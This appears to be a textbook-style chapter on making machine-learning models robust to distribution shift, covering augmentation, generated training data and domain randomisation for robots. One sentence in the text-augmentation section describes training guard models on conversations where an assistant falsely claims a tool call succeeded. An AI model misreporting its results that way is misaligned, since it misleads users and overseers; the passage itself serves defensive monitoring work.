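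To test this, they added one wave at a time to the test images and measured the errors. The model trained with noise was far more robust than the ordinary model to high-frequency waves, but less robust to the lowest frequencies.

Frequency does not explain everything, however. When Yin and colleagues trained a model with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog, accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a model can ignore fine detail but loses too much if it ignores broad patterns, which contain most of the information in a natural image. A team also cannot assume that its model is weak at the same frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that a model's weak frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the network's design.

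AutoAugment's results suggest that a varied set of alterations is safer than one strong alteration, although it made pixelated images slightly harder to recognise. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a general theory that some alterations steer training towards solutions that barely change when the model's parameters change slightly, and that such solutions tolerate shifts better. In the paper's experiments, some alterations brought no such gain.

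### Tests that resemble the training alterations

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained on every available corruption except one, then tested on the one they had left out. When they left out shot noise, accuracy on it rose from 68% to 93%. But the training corruptions included speckle noise and impulse noise, which look much like shot noise, so this was hardly a test of an unfamiliar corruption.

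Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that resemblances of this kind explain much of augmentation's success. In one experiment, models trained with geometric alterations did much better on motion blur than a model trained on unaltered images, though none had trained on blur. The software had overlaid shifted copies of each image, which looks like blur. Colour alterations gave no improvement.

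To measure resemblance, they used the internal representation g(x) that an ordinary image network computes just before it gives its answer. They represented an alteration t by the average change it causes:

f(t) = average over images of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the distance between the corruption's average f and the average f of the closest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the method. The measure uses the closest sample because a model can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, a model trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

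They then trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, though not for brightness, models trained with alterations closer to the corruption tended to make fewer errors (the rank correlation was above 0.6).

If the gains come from resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new types, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns, and chose the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C. They set the severity so that an ordinary model had about the same error rate on both sets. The error rates below are not divided by AlexNet's.

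| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in a random square) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix each score about nine points better than ordinary training on ImageNet-C. On the ten dissimilar corruptions, AugMix's advantage falls to about five points and Patch Gaussian's to about one. The choice of corruptions matters a great deal, since leaving out two of the ten reduces Patch Gaussian's advantage to 0.2 points.

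It is therefore not enough to remove the exact test corruptions from the training alterations, as AugMix does. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting alterations like any other data, with some for training, others that look different for validation, and a further set for the final test. The forklift company might train with blur and darkness, tune on glare, and use a smeared lens only in the final test.

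### Targeted augmentation

General-purpose alterations do little to prepare a model for shifts they don't resemble, such as a move to a new hospital. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, propose designing the alteration around the shift. They sort the features of an input by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label in new domains. In a wildlife photograph, the pattern of trees behind the animal varies between cameras and doesn't reliably indicate the species. The habitat also varies between cameras, but it helps predict the species in new places because, for example, African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. A targeted augmentation randomises the misleading features that vary between domains and keeps the useful ones.

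For iWildCam, they used the following procedure.

1. Cut the animal out of the photograph, using an outline from existing software.
2. List the training cameras that have photographed the same species.
3. Choose an empty photograph from one of those cameras at random. The training set had 48,021 empty photographs among 129,809.
4. Paste the animal onto it and keep the label.

The second step roughly preserves the habitat. Without it, the software would paste elephants into forests where no elephants live. Pasting onto backgrounds from any camera gave a macro F1 of 34.7 on new cameras. Using only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species gave 36.5, almost as good as the 36.7 from pasting only within the same country.

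In Camelyon17, the misleading feature was the colour of the stain that laboratories apply to tissue. The augmentation software estimates the amount of each dye at every pixel, multiplies it by a random factor close to 1, adds a small random amount, and converts the result back into an image. The shapes of the cells, which indicate cancer, stay the same.

| Training method | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | Camelyon17, new hospital (accuracy) |
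|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2% |
| mixup | 28.9 | 69.4% |
| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9% |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3% |
| Targeted | 36.5 | 90.5% |

Gao and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning attempts, using validation cameras or a validation hospital that differed from the final test domains. RandAugment helped on both datasets, but on iWildCam it raised out-of-distribution accuracy only as much as the usual relationship with in-distribution accuracy would predict. The targeted method raised it beyond that prediction, a gain known as effective robustness.

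They explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model. Let C be the extra error that a model makes in new domains if it ignores everything that varies between domains, including useful features such as habitat. If there are p such features and only D training domains, with D smaller than p, a model trained without augmentation has an extra error of at least

C × (1 − D/p)

With 505 features and 101 cameras, the extra error is at least 80% of C, however many photographs each camera takes, because the model has seen too few cameras to learn which features matter. General-purpose alterations leave this lower limit unchanged. Randomising everything that varies between domains is no better, because the extra error then stays at exactly C. With targeted augmentation, the model has to learn only about the useful features, and once there are enough cameras, its extra error falls roughly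 in proportion to (log D)/D.

The calculation assumes unlimited examples from each domain. In simulations with few examples, general-purpose alterations did help, because they stopped the model from memorising individual examples. That may be why RandAugment worked fairly well on the real data.

A targeted augmentation requires someone to know which features are misleading, and the shift list is a natural place to start. The forklift company might reason as follows (the entries are invented):

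| Expected change | Possible alteration | Danger to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Other floors and shelving | Paste people onto empty footage from other warehouses | A person may land outside the lane |
| Dark afternoons under lamps | Reduce the brightness and add a yellow tint | The person may become invisible |
| A wider lens | Warp the image as the new lens would | The edges of the lane move |
| Visitors without vests | Recolour the vests as ordinary clothes | Slight, but reflective strips may remain as a cue |
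| Workers kneeling | None that looks realistic | Staged recordings are better |

### Audio and text

Developers of audio models can add background noise, change the volume or filter out some pitches. Gao and colleagues tested several alterations on five-second recordings of birds, using nine microphones for training and three others for testing. SpecAugment, a speech-recognition method that hides random stretches of time and bands of pitch, raised macro F1 on the training microphones from 70.0 to 71.4 but lowered it on the new ones from 27.8 to 22.8. It may have hidden parts of the birdsong, or background sounds that indicate the habitat. Filtering out random high or low pitches raised the score on the new microphones to 31.8. The targeted method, which pasted each call onto a birdless recording from the same region and varied the microphone's apparent settings, raised it to 37.8. When the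 birdless recordings could come from any region, the score was 33.7. Only three microphones were used for testing, so the exact figures could change a good deal with different ones.

Text is harder to alter safely, because one word can reverse the meaning. Developers can replace words with synonyms, add typing errors, or translate a sentence into another language and back. But replacing "sick" with "ill" would turn a young customer's praise into a complaint while keeping the label "praise". For a classifier of toxic comments, swapping the names of demographic groups can reduce the model's reliance on those names, since "I am a gay man" and "I am a Christian man" are equally harmless. Some insults work only against one group, though, so a person should check a sample. Developers can also change the label on purpose. Some guard models had apparently learned to treat any use of a software tool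 as safe. To counter this, a developer could copy a safe conversation, change only the tool's output to an error message so that the assistant's claim of success is false, and label the copy unsafe.

### Augmentation for pretrained models

Most of these experiments used networks trained from scratch or pretrained on ImageNet. Hundreds of millions of web images already include many kinds of lighting, blur and background, so altered examples may add less to a model pretrained on them. Mintun and colleagues tested a large network pretrained on a huge collection of loosely labelled photographs, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the dissimilar corruptions, both lower than with AugMix, but it was also a bigger network.

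Models pretrained on web-scale data can still be sensitive to altered inputs. In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) applied nine common alterations to images and measured how far CLIP's internal representations moved. Noise and changes of perspective were among the alterations that moved them most. A large movement does not necessarily cause a wrong answer, but it suggests which alterations to test first.

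The most direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who also trained a large CLIP model further on their two image datasets, with and without targeted augmentation.

| Test | Starting model | Without augmentation | With targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | Pretrained on ImageNet | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | CLIP | 43.5 | 45.5 |
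| Camelyon17, new hospital (accuracy) | Untrained | 65.2% | 90.5% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital (accuracy) | CLIP | 96.0% | 97.1% |

The gains with CLIP are much smaller in percentage points, but on the tissue images augmentation still cut the error rate from 4.0% to 2.9%, a reduction of more than a quarter. CLIP without augmentation did better than the other networks with it, so a team that could make only one of the two changes would have gained more here by switching to CLIP.

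Newer studies find that augmentation can still help, within limits. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared training methods on data with several shifts at once. Some augmentation methods beat large pretrained models when training started from ImageNet-pretrained weights, but not when it started from scratch, and only where the training data contained no shortcut. Shortcuts were harder to overcome than the other shifts, even in combination. Most of the analysis used two datasets, one of simple shapes and one of celebrity portraits.

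Adding more augmentation may help little when training already uses a lot. *ForAug* (2025) tested a method that recombines objects and backgrounds from ImageNet images, applying it to ten networks alongside five existing sets of augmentations. The method helped consistently when the existing augmentations were weak or moderate. When they included RandAugment with mixup and CutMix, the gains shrank for smaller networks, but larger ones still benefited.

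*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant method that consistently improves robustness to image corruption. That is a fair description of the average result, but the losses in fog and at low contrast show why a team should check each corruption separately. With a pretrained model, the comparison takes fairly little computing. The forklift company can continue training two copies of its chosen network on the same footage, one with the alterations and one without, then compare them on the validation warehouses, with separate figures for dark footage and for visitors without vests.

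## Adding examples made by generative models

A generative model, trained on a large collection of examples to produce new ones, can supply cases the forklift company has never filmed, such as a person kneeling behind a pallet or the loading yard under snow. Darkening, cropping and pasting only rework what the company's photographs already contain, so they could not realistically turn a standing worker into a kneeling one. A hospital could likewise generate images of a rare disease in a group of patients with few recorded cases. The developer of a customer-service program could have a language model rewrite "My parcel hasn't arrived" in Scots, as "Ma parcel's no come yet", and keep the label "late delivery".

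### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, software mixes a real image x with random noise ε:

noisy image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

Here a lies between 1 (no noise) and 0 (only noise). A neural network receives the noisy image, often with a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps. A caption such as "a cow in snow" guides each estimate.

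The same network can edit a photograph. The software adds a moderate amount of noise, which hides the detail but leaves the layout, and the network then removes the noise, guided by a new caption. With a = 0.25, the starting point is 0.5 times the photograph plus 0.87 times the noise. A cow in a pasture can become a cow in the same pose on snow. More noise allows a bigger change but makes the cow itself more likely to change.

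### From missing cases to a tested model

A team can add generated examples as follows.

1. Find the missing cases. Go through the shift list and count the training examples for each combination of label and condition.
2. Generate examples of the missing combinations, for every label. If all the generated images show a person in the lane and all the empty lanes are real, the model can learn to treat the generator's typical blur as a sign of a person.
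3. Filter out wrong labels and unrealistic output. Software can do a first pass, but a person who knows the subject should check a sample. For the Scots messages, that means a Scots speaker.
4. Mix the rest with real data. The best share of generated examples varies with the task and the amount of real data, so train versions with several different shares.
5. Test on real held-out data, since generated test images could contain the same mistakes as generated training images.

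Leakage is also a risk with generators, so the team must keep its test domains out of any data it uses to adapt a generator. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) describes DA-Fusion, a method with two precautions meant to prevent leakage from the generator's original training data, one applied to the generator and one to the data.

### Editing photographs with captions

*Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALIA, a method that automates much of this work. A captioning model describes the training photographs, and GPT-4 lists the settings mentioned in a sample of the captions, leaving out the animals. A diffusion model then edits the photographs to match those settings, using prompts such as "a photo of a cardinal on rocks".

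Dunlap and colleagues then filter the edited images, first using CLIP to remove obvious failures and then using a classifier trained on the original photographs. They discard images that this classifier confidently labels correctly, because the edit probably changed too little to be useful, and images it confidently mislabels, because the edit probably damaged the animal.

Dunlap and colleagues report that on part of iWildCam, ALIA beat ordinary augmentation, images generated from text alone, and even adding about 2,200 real photographs. The results were less clear on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset with a strong shortcut. All 874 land birds in its training set were shown on land, and all 265 waterbirds were shown on water. According to the survey, ALIA raised class-balanced accuracy by 7% over other augmentation methods, but adding 839 real images gave better overall accuracy. The real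 images had an advantage because they all showed the pairings of bird and background missing from the training set.

On a third dataset, of bird species, ordinary augmentation beat ALIA after Dunlap and colleagues found a bug in the code that saved their models and reran the experiments. The bird test had no deliberate shift between training and test photographs, so images with new settings may have helped less.

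ALIA also chooses its edits without checking which images the model gets wrong. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises this and describes a method that revises its captions using feedback from the model being trained. The paper reports better results than ALIA with less data. In *ASPIRE*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues target shortcuts directly by adding images that lack the misleading feature. In the cows and camels example, these would be images of cows without grass.

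### Three kinds of medical image

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) report the most extensive medical test in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained a diffusion model on labelled images and, where available, unlabelled ones. The model generated images for a given diagnosis and, in some versions, also for a given hospital or patient sex. They used it to generate images with equal numbers from each group, while keeping each disease as common as in the original data, and trained a classifier on the real and generated images together.

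| Images | Labelled training data | Test data from elsewhere | Result with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | 302,436 images from three hospitals | 85,054 images from another hospital | Accuracy 48.5% higher than with no augmentation |
| Chest X-rays | 201,055 images from one collection | 17,723 images from another | Average AUC 5.2% higher, gap between the sexes 44.6% smaller |
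| Skin conditions | Up to 16,530 cases from Hawaii and California | 6,639 images from Australia | Sensitivity to high-risk conditions 63.5% higher, gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller |

(AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches. The accuracy and AUC gains are relative, so a rise from 60% to 90% would count as 50%.)

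The best model in the tissue tests used both generated images and random recolouring, an ordinary form of augmentation. Its accuracy was only 3.2% higher than with recolouring alone, so recolouring accounts for most of the 48.5%. Generated images helped more when labels were scarce, in tests where two of the three hospitals supplied only 100 labelled images each.

The skin result comes from an extreme case. Ktena and colleagues removed training images until the less common sex had at most 100, and that sex was the more common one in the Australian test. The generator had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian collection. A team with unlabelled images from a new site can do the same, but the result doesn't show how the method would work at a site the team knows nothing about. The X-ray experiment is better evidence on that question because its generator used no images from the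 test collection, and its gain was smaller.

In the 2023 preprint, Ktena and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to rate 488 generated skin images each. The dermatologists judged about half of the images good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% dermatologists achieved on real photographs. The generated images improved the classifier even though many showed the disease poorly.

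### Real images from the generator's own training set

A team that pays for generated images may be overlooking better real photographs. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, was trained on LAION, a dataset that anyone can search for photographs of the same things.

The objection has a mathematical basis in the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, such as how many engines an aircraft has, D the generator's training data, and G the images it produces from what it learned. Then

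I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Generated images cannot reveal more about the aircraft than the training data did. They could still be more useful if they presented the information in a form that was easier to learn from, so the question needs an experiment.

In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared generated and real images as training data for five recognition tasks. For each task, they generated images with Stable Diffusion and retrieved real ones from LAION, either by searching captions for the class name or by using CLIP to find close matches. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model on each set separately. Retrieved images worked as well as or better than generated ones on every task, and generated images sometimes lowered accuracy.

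Identifying aircraft models was the task most favourable to generated images. The original CLIP model scored 64.9% after a final layer was trained on the task's own photographs. Further training on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while 139,000 retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the model worse.

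Many generated aircraft had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion restore them, to separate the effect of such mistakes from that of general flaws in the images. Even slight processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, so the general flaws mattered. The mistakes also mattered, because heavily processed photographs with correct engines were still much better for training than fully generated images.

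Geng and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results for networks trained from scratch. One such experiment started with a tenth of ImageNet and doubled it in different ways:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A tenth of ImageNet | 57.2% |
| With images from the best generation method | 61.2% |
| With images retrieved from LAION | 62.6% |
| With another tenth of ImageNet | 70.2% |

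Retrieved images worked better than generated ones by 1.4 points, but more images from the original source worked much better than either. If the forklift company can film in another warehouse, that footage will probably help more than retrieved or generated images.

In these experiments, Geng and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test sets and left robustness to later work. Their results show that retrieval is the baseline a generator has to beat, though a generator might still do better than retrieval on shifted data.

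### When there is nothing to retrieve

Geng and colleagues accept that generated images remain useful when a team can't search the generator's training data because a company keeps it secret or the law protects it. A web collection may also contain few relevant images. Geng and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images and used it to generate training data. A classifier trained on the generated data beat one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION.

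This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the adapted generator was trained on medical images that LAION lacked. Ktena and colleagues' tissue generator was similarly trained on 1.8 million unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier cannot use directly. Their X-ray generator had no data from a second hospital, so its benefit probably came from balancing the groups and varying the examples, much as ordinary augmentation does.

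A generator can also combine things that rarely appear together. For example, a search for photographs of forklifts in snow may find almost nothing, but a generator that has learned about each from separate photographs can produce such images. Geng and colleagues suggest generating these missing combinations as the next step for research. In a related case, *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025) used generated images to teach a visual question-answering model to recognise new or easily confused things from one example each. Accuracy on a set of novel species was 12.3 percentage points higher than with the best existing augmentation methods, and it was 5.1 and 6.0 points higher on two other datasets.

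### Choosing among generated images

Generators tend to produce typical examples. A thousand generated images of horses may include far too many that show the horse standing side-on in a field. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether selecting better from a fixed pool of generated images would help.

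They first sort the real images in each class. An image counts as typical if it is the closest match to at least one other image in the class, and as unusual otherwise. They then compare each generated image with real ones. Let s be the generated image's features, r those of a real image, and t a typical reference point (for an unusual image, the nearest typical one). The score is

fidelity = cos(s, r)
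diversity = −cos(t − r, s − r)
score = α × diversity + (1 − α) × fidelity

Diversity is 1 if the change from the real image to the generated one is directly away from the typical example, and −1 if it is directly towards it. Suppose two generated images both have a fidelity of 0.9, but one has a diversity of 0.5 and the other −0.5. With α at 0.5, they score 0.7 and 0.2, so the method ranks the less typical one higher.

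The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for two networks trained from scratch on real images and 3 million selected images.

| Generated images added | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 69.3% |
| Chosen at random | 73.5% | 72.1% |
| Best match to the label according to CLIP | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| Chosen by fidelity and diversity | 74.0% | 73.3% |

Most of the gain came from adding generated images, and selecting them carefully added about a point or less. The popular CLIP filter did worse than random selection, apparently because it favours typical images. Geng and colleagues had used it on their own images, which may have reduced their variety. It is therefore better to use CLIP to discard clear failures, as ALIA does, than to keep only the highest-scoring images.

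Liu and colleagues also tested their models on nine shifted datasets, including ImageNetV2, sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. The models trained on their selection of generated images did best on all nine. But the competing models were trained on other selections from the same generated pools, so the tests don't show whether the selected images would beat retrieved photographs.

The best value of α depended on the generator. Fidelity mattered most with an older generator that made poorer images, but diversity became more important with better generators and larger training sets. This may help reconcile these results with those of Ktena and colleagues, who suspected that their generated skin images helped because they were textbook examples. Clear pictures of melanoma were scarce in their real data, whereas ImageNet has plenty of ordinary pictures of horses.

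### Conditions missing from the generator's training data

If a diffusion model's training images include no examples of a condition, the model will still produce an image from a caption naming that condition, but it has not been trained to make that image accurate. For example, a generator trained on few thermal images may depict a kneeling worker in an ordinary night photograph coloured purple and orange when asked for a thermal image, with the reflective vest glowing as it would under a lamp. A thermal camera records heat, so the real vest could look quite different. Training the forklift system on such images would teach it a false cue.

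Using a generator to combine familiar things is safer, but it can fail when one changes how the other looks. A generator that has learned from images of a disease on pale skin, and of dark skin without the disease, may just darken the picture, although the disease may look different on dark skin. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may fail to produce a particular disease in a particular group, produce only one version of it, or produce it incorrectly, so that the classifier makes confident mistakes. Non-experts may not notice because the images look realistic.

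Rare cases raise a similar problem even when the generator has some examples. If it learned a disease from 20 patients, 10,000 generated images still reflect what those 20 patients looked like, and some may be near-copies of their photographs. A dermatologist can filter out implausible images, but that doesn't add the variety of patients nobody photographed. Liu and colleagues' method also needs real reference images from the target conditions. The hospital should collect at least a small set of real cases from the under-represented group and reserve some for testing. The forklift company has to record real footage with its thermal cameras.

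## Training in simulation with randomised conditions

A simulator is a program that computes how a modelled world changes after each action, such as what happens if a forklift brakes half a second late. A team can therefore use it to train a policy, the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into movements. A generated image of a person kneeling behind a pallet can help train a detector, but it contains no information about the consequences of braking late.

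Many policies learn by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a reward when they work and gradually favours those that earned more. This takes so many attempts that a real robot would wreck itself or its surroundings. Simulated crashes do no physical damage, and thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once, faster than real time. The simulator also records where every object is, so nobody has to label the images. It can produce rare events on demand, for example by making a worker step out from behind a shelf in every tenth run instead of once a year.

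### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, trace the sim-to-real gap to many separate simplifications. These are some of the main ones:

| Part of the simulation | Common simplification | What happens in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | An ideal pinhole camera | Lens flare, and images that skew when the camera moves |
| Contact | Rigid objects that touch at points | Materials bend, and friction changes with speed |
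| Sensors | Random noise of constant strength | Noise that varies with temperature, movement and surfaces |
| Motors and messages | Commands take effect at once | Delays, lost messages, slack gears and sagging batteries |
| Other people | Set routes and simple reactions | Behaviour that depends on context and may be irrational |

They distinguish these differences from the resulting loss of performance. A crude simulator is good enough if the policy doesn't depend on anything the simulator gets wrong.

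The loss in performance from simulation to reality varies between robots. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested one walking policy on seven humanoid robots. Each had to walk at 0.6 metres per second for ten seconds, five times in simulation and five times in reality. All seven kept to the speed less accurately in reality, and the gap was larger for full-size robots. The researchers attribute this difference partly to looser joints.

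### Averaging over many simulators

Domain randomisation trains a model in many versions of the simulator. Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be a list of settings, such as the brightness of the lamp and the weight of a cup, and let ρ be the distribution from which the team draws them. If L(θ, ξ) is the loss of a model with parameters θ under those settings, training looks for the θ that minimises

average loss = E[L(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ρ

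The software draws new settings, runs the simulation, adjusts the model's parameters θ slightly and repeats. In reinforcement learning, it maximises the average reward, which is equivalent to minimising the average loss when the loss is the negative reward.

Data augmentation also varies the training examples, but *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) points out that it can only alter an observation after the simulator or camera has produced it. Domain randomisation changes the scene itself, so if a team moves a simulated lamp, for example, all the shadows move too.

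Some settings, such as the colour of the table, don't affect the right answer, and randomising them removes possible shortcuts. The right grip does depend on friction, so a policy can't ignore it and has to work across the whole range.

### A worked example with a grasping robot

Suppose a robot arm with two fingers must pick up a plastic cup that weighs 2 newtons (about 200 grams), guided by one camera. The team measures the real set-up and chooses somewhat wider ranges for training (the numbers are invented):

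| Setting | Measured | Range in training | What the policy has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the lighting | 300 to 800 lux over a day | 100 to 1,500 lux | To find the cup in dim and bright images |
| Friction coefficient of fingers on cup | About 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.7 | To grip firmly enough for a slippery cup |
| Camera position | Within 1 cm of the plan | Up to 3 cm off in any direction | To locate the cup relative to the fingers, not by its place in the image |

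One attempt might use 240 lux, a friction coefficient of 0.41 and a camera 2 cm too far left. The next might use 1,100 lux, a friction coefficient of 0.66 and a camera 1 cm too high. If the loss is 1 when the robot drops or dents the cup and 0 otherwise, the average loss across attempts is the failure rate.

A finger that presses with force F can support a weight of at most μF, where μ is the friction coefficient. Two fingers can support 2μF, so to hold the 2-newton cup, each must press with at least 1/μ newtons. That is 2 newtons for the real cup and about 2.9 for the slipperiest simulated one. A policy that always squeezes with 3 newtons will succeed across the whole range.

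Suppose instead that the team skips the measurement and draws μ evenly from 0.1 to 1.0 to be safe, and that the cup dents above 5 newtons. The slipperiest cup would need 10 newtons, so no fixed grip force works across the whole range. Squeezing with 5 newtons fails least often, since it works whenever μ is at least 0.2, which covers eight-ninths of the range. The robot would then squeeze the real cup two and a half times as hard as necessary, and a slightly softer cup would dent. A policy with a memory of recent sensor readings could do better by starting gently and tightening its grip when the cup slips.

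### What to measure and what to randomise

For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important physical values as accurately as is practical, then randomising what remains uncertain. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that measurement also makes the randomised simulations more likely to include one close to reality.

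To check its measurements, a team can record a real robot's movements, give the simulated robot the same commands and compare the results. Aljalbout and colleagues define the error over T time steps as

replay error = (1/T) × sum of ‖simulated state − real state‖²

where the state includes such things as the positions of the joints. The team adjusts the simulator until the error is small. It can do this for the arm's joints and motors, but probably not for every cup the robot will meet, so the cups need wider ranges.

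Published ranges are often broad. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by random factors between 0.3 and 3. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) applies a random push to a simulated humanoid every five seconds. But drawing each setting separately can produce impossible combinations, such as a heavy cup with the inertia of a light one, and a policy may learn the wrong behaviour from them.

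### Random textures, 2017

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) showed in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that simulated training images don't have to look realistic. They trained networks to locate a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single webcam image. The software gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checkerboard pattern. It also varied the lights, added up to ten other objects and placed the camera at random within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box.

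On 480 real photographs, the networks located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Tobin and colleagues then left out parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average error on real images in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | Among other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
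| No random noise in the images | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera position | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects in training | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Accuracy also fell considerably with fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, a network trained on 1,000 images did about as well as one trained on 10,000, so the variety of textures again mattered more than the number of images.

A real robot used two of the detectors to pick up objects from a cluttered table and succeeded in 38 of 40 trials. The networks only located the object, and standard planning software controlled the arm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about contact physics, which is harder to simulate.

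### Automatic domain randomisation

Choosing ranges by hand becomes difficult when there are dozens of settings. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe a method that OpenAI developed to choose them automatically:

1. Start with a single simulator, set to the values measured on the real robot. Every range has zero width.
2. Pick one setting and one end of its range at random. Fix the setting at that value and draw all the others from their current ranges.
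3. Run the policy and record its score. Repeat until there are enough scores for that end of the range.
4. If the average score is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Throughout, keep training the policy on settings drawn from the current ranges.

Suppose the grasping robot's friction range has reached 0.4 to 0.6, the step is 0.05 and the thresholds are 80% and 40%. If the robot succeeds in 85% of attempts at 0.4, the range becomes 0.35 to 0.6. If it later succeeds in only 30% of attempts at 0.35, the lower end returns to 0.4.

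The policy therefore trains on easy conditions first. In simulated tests, Akkaya and colleagues found that this was much faster than training with fixed ranges from the start, and that training took longer when the fixed ranges were wider.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

Researchers used randomised simulation to train a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Existing software computed the moves, and the policy had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. Three cameras tracked the cube's position, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. In most tests, sensors inside a modified cube measured the angles of its faces.

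Akkaya and colleagues calibrated the simulated hand carefully, adding tendons and pulleys so that its fingers bent like the real ones. They modelled the cube only roughly and relied on randomisation to make up for the inaccuracies. The policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

In the real tests, the hand had to take a solved cube to a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving it. This took 26 turns and 17 flips, or 43 steps in total. Each policy had ten trials.

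| How the ranges were chosen | Source of face angles | Average steps completed | Reached halfway | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, two weeks of training | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatically, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

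The best policy finished in two of ten trials, and in none when it had to rely on cameras for the face angles. Its advantage over the policy with hand-chosen ranges also partly reflects much more computing and many other improvements. An easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions, allows a fairer comparison because the two policies trained for the same time and differed only in how the researchers set the ranges. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better, averaging 42.5 successes in a row against 40.5 for the policy with automatic ranges. On the real hand, it averaged 2.7 against 13.3.

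Randomisation mattered even more for the network that located the cube. On real images, it cut the average error in the cube's orientation from 129 degrees to about 8, though the error in simulation rose from 4 degrees to about 7.

The policy had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it adapted to each cube. In simulation, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and failures were most common early. The researchers could predict from the memory alone, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger than average. On the real hand, the policy still managed several turns and flips when they put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, although they didn't measure how often it succeeded.

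Changes to the equipment reduced performance more. A block-turning policy from an earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when the researchers ran it again, presumably because they had since modified both the hand and the simulation.

### Walking robots

Researchers now often train legged robots entirely in simulation. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a humanoid used its depth camera and joint sensors to cross stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams. It succeeded in 37 of 40 trials without any training on the real robot. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 80% to 97%, and the researchers tested only one model of robot.

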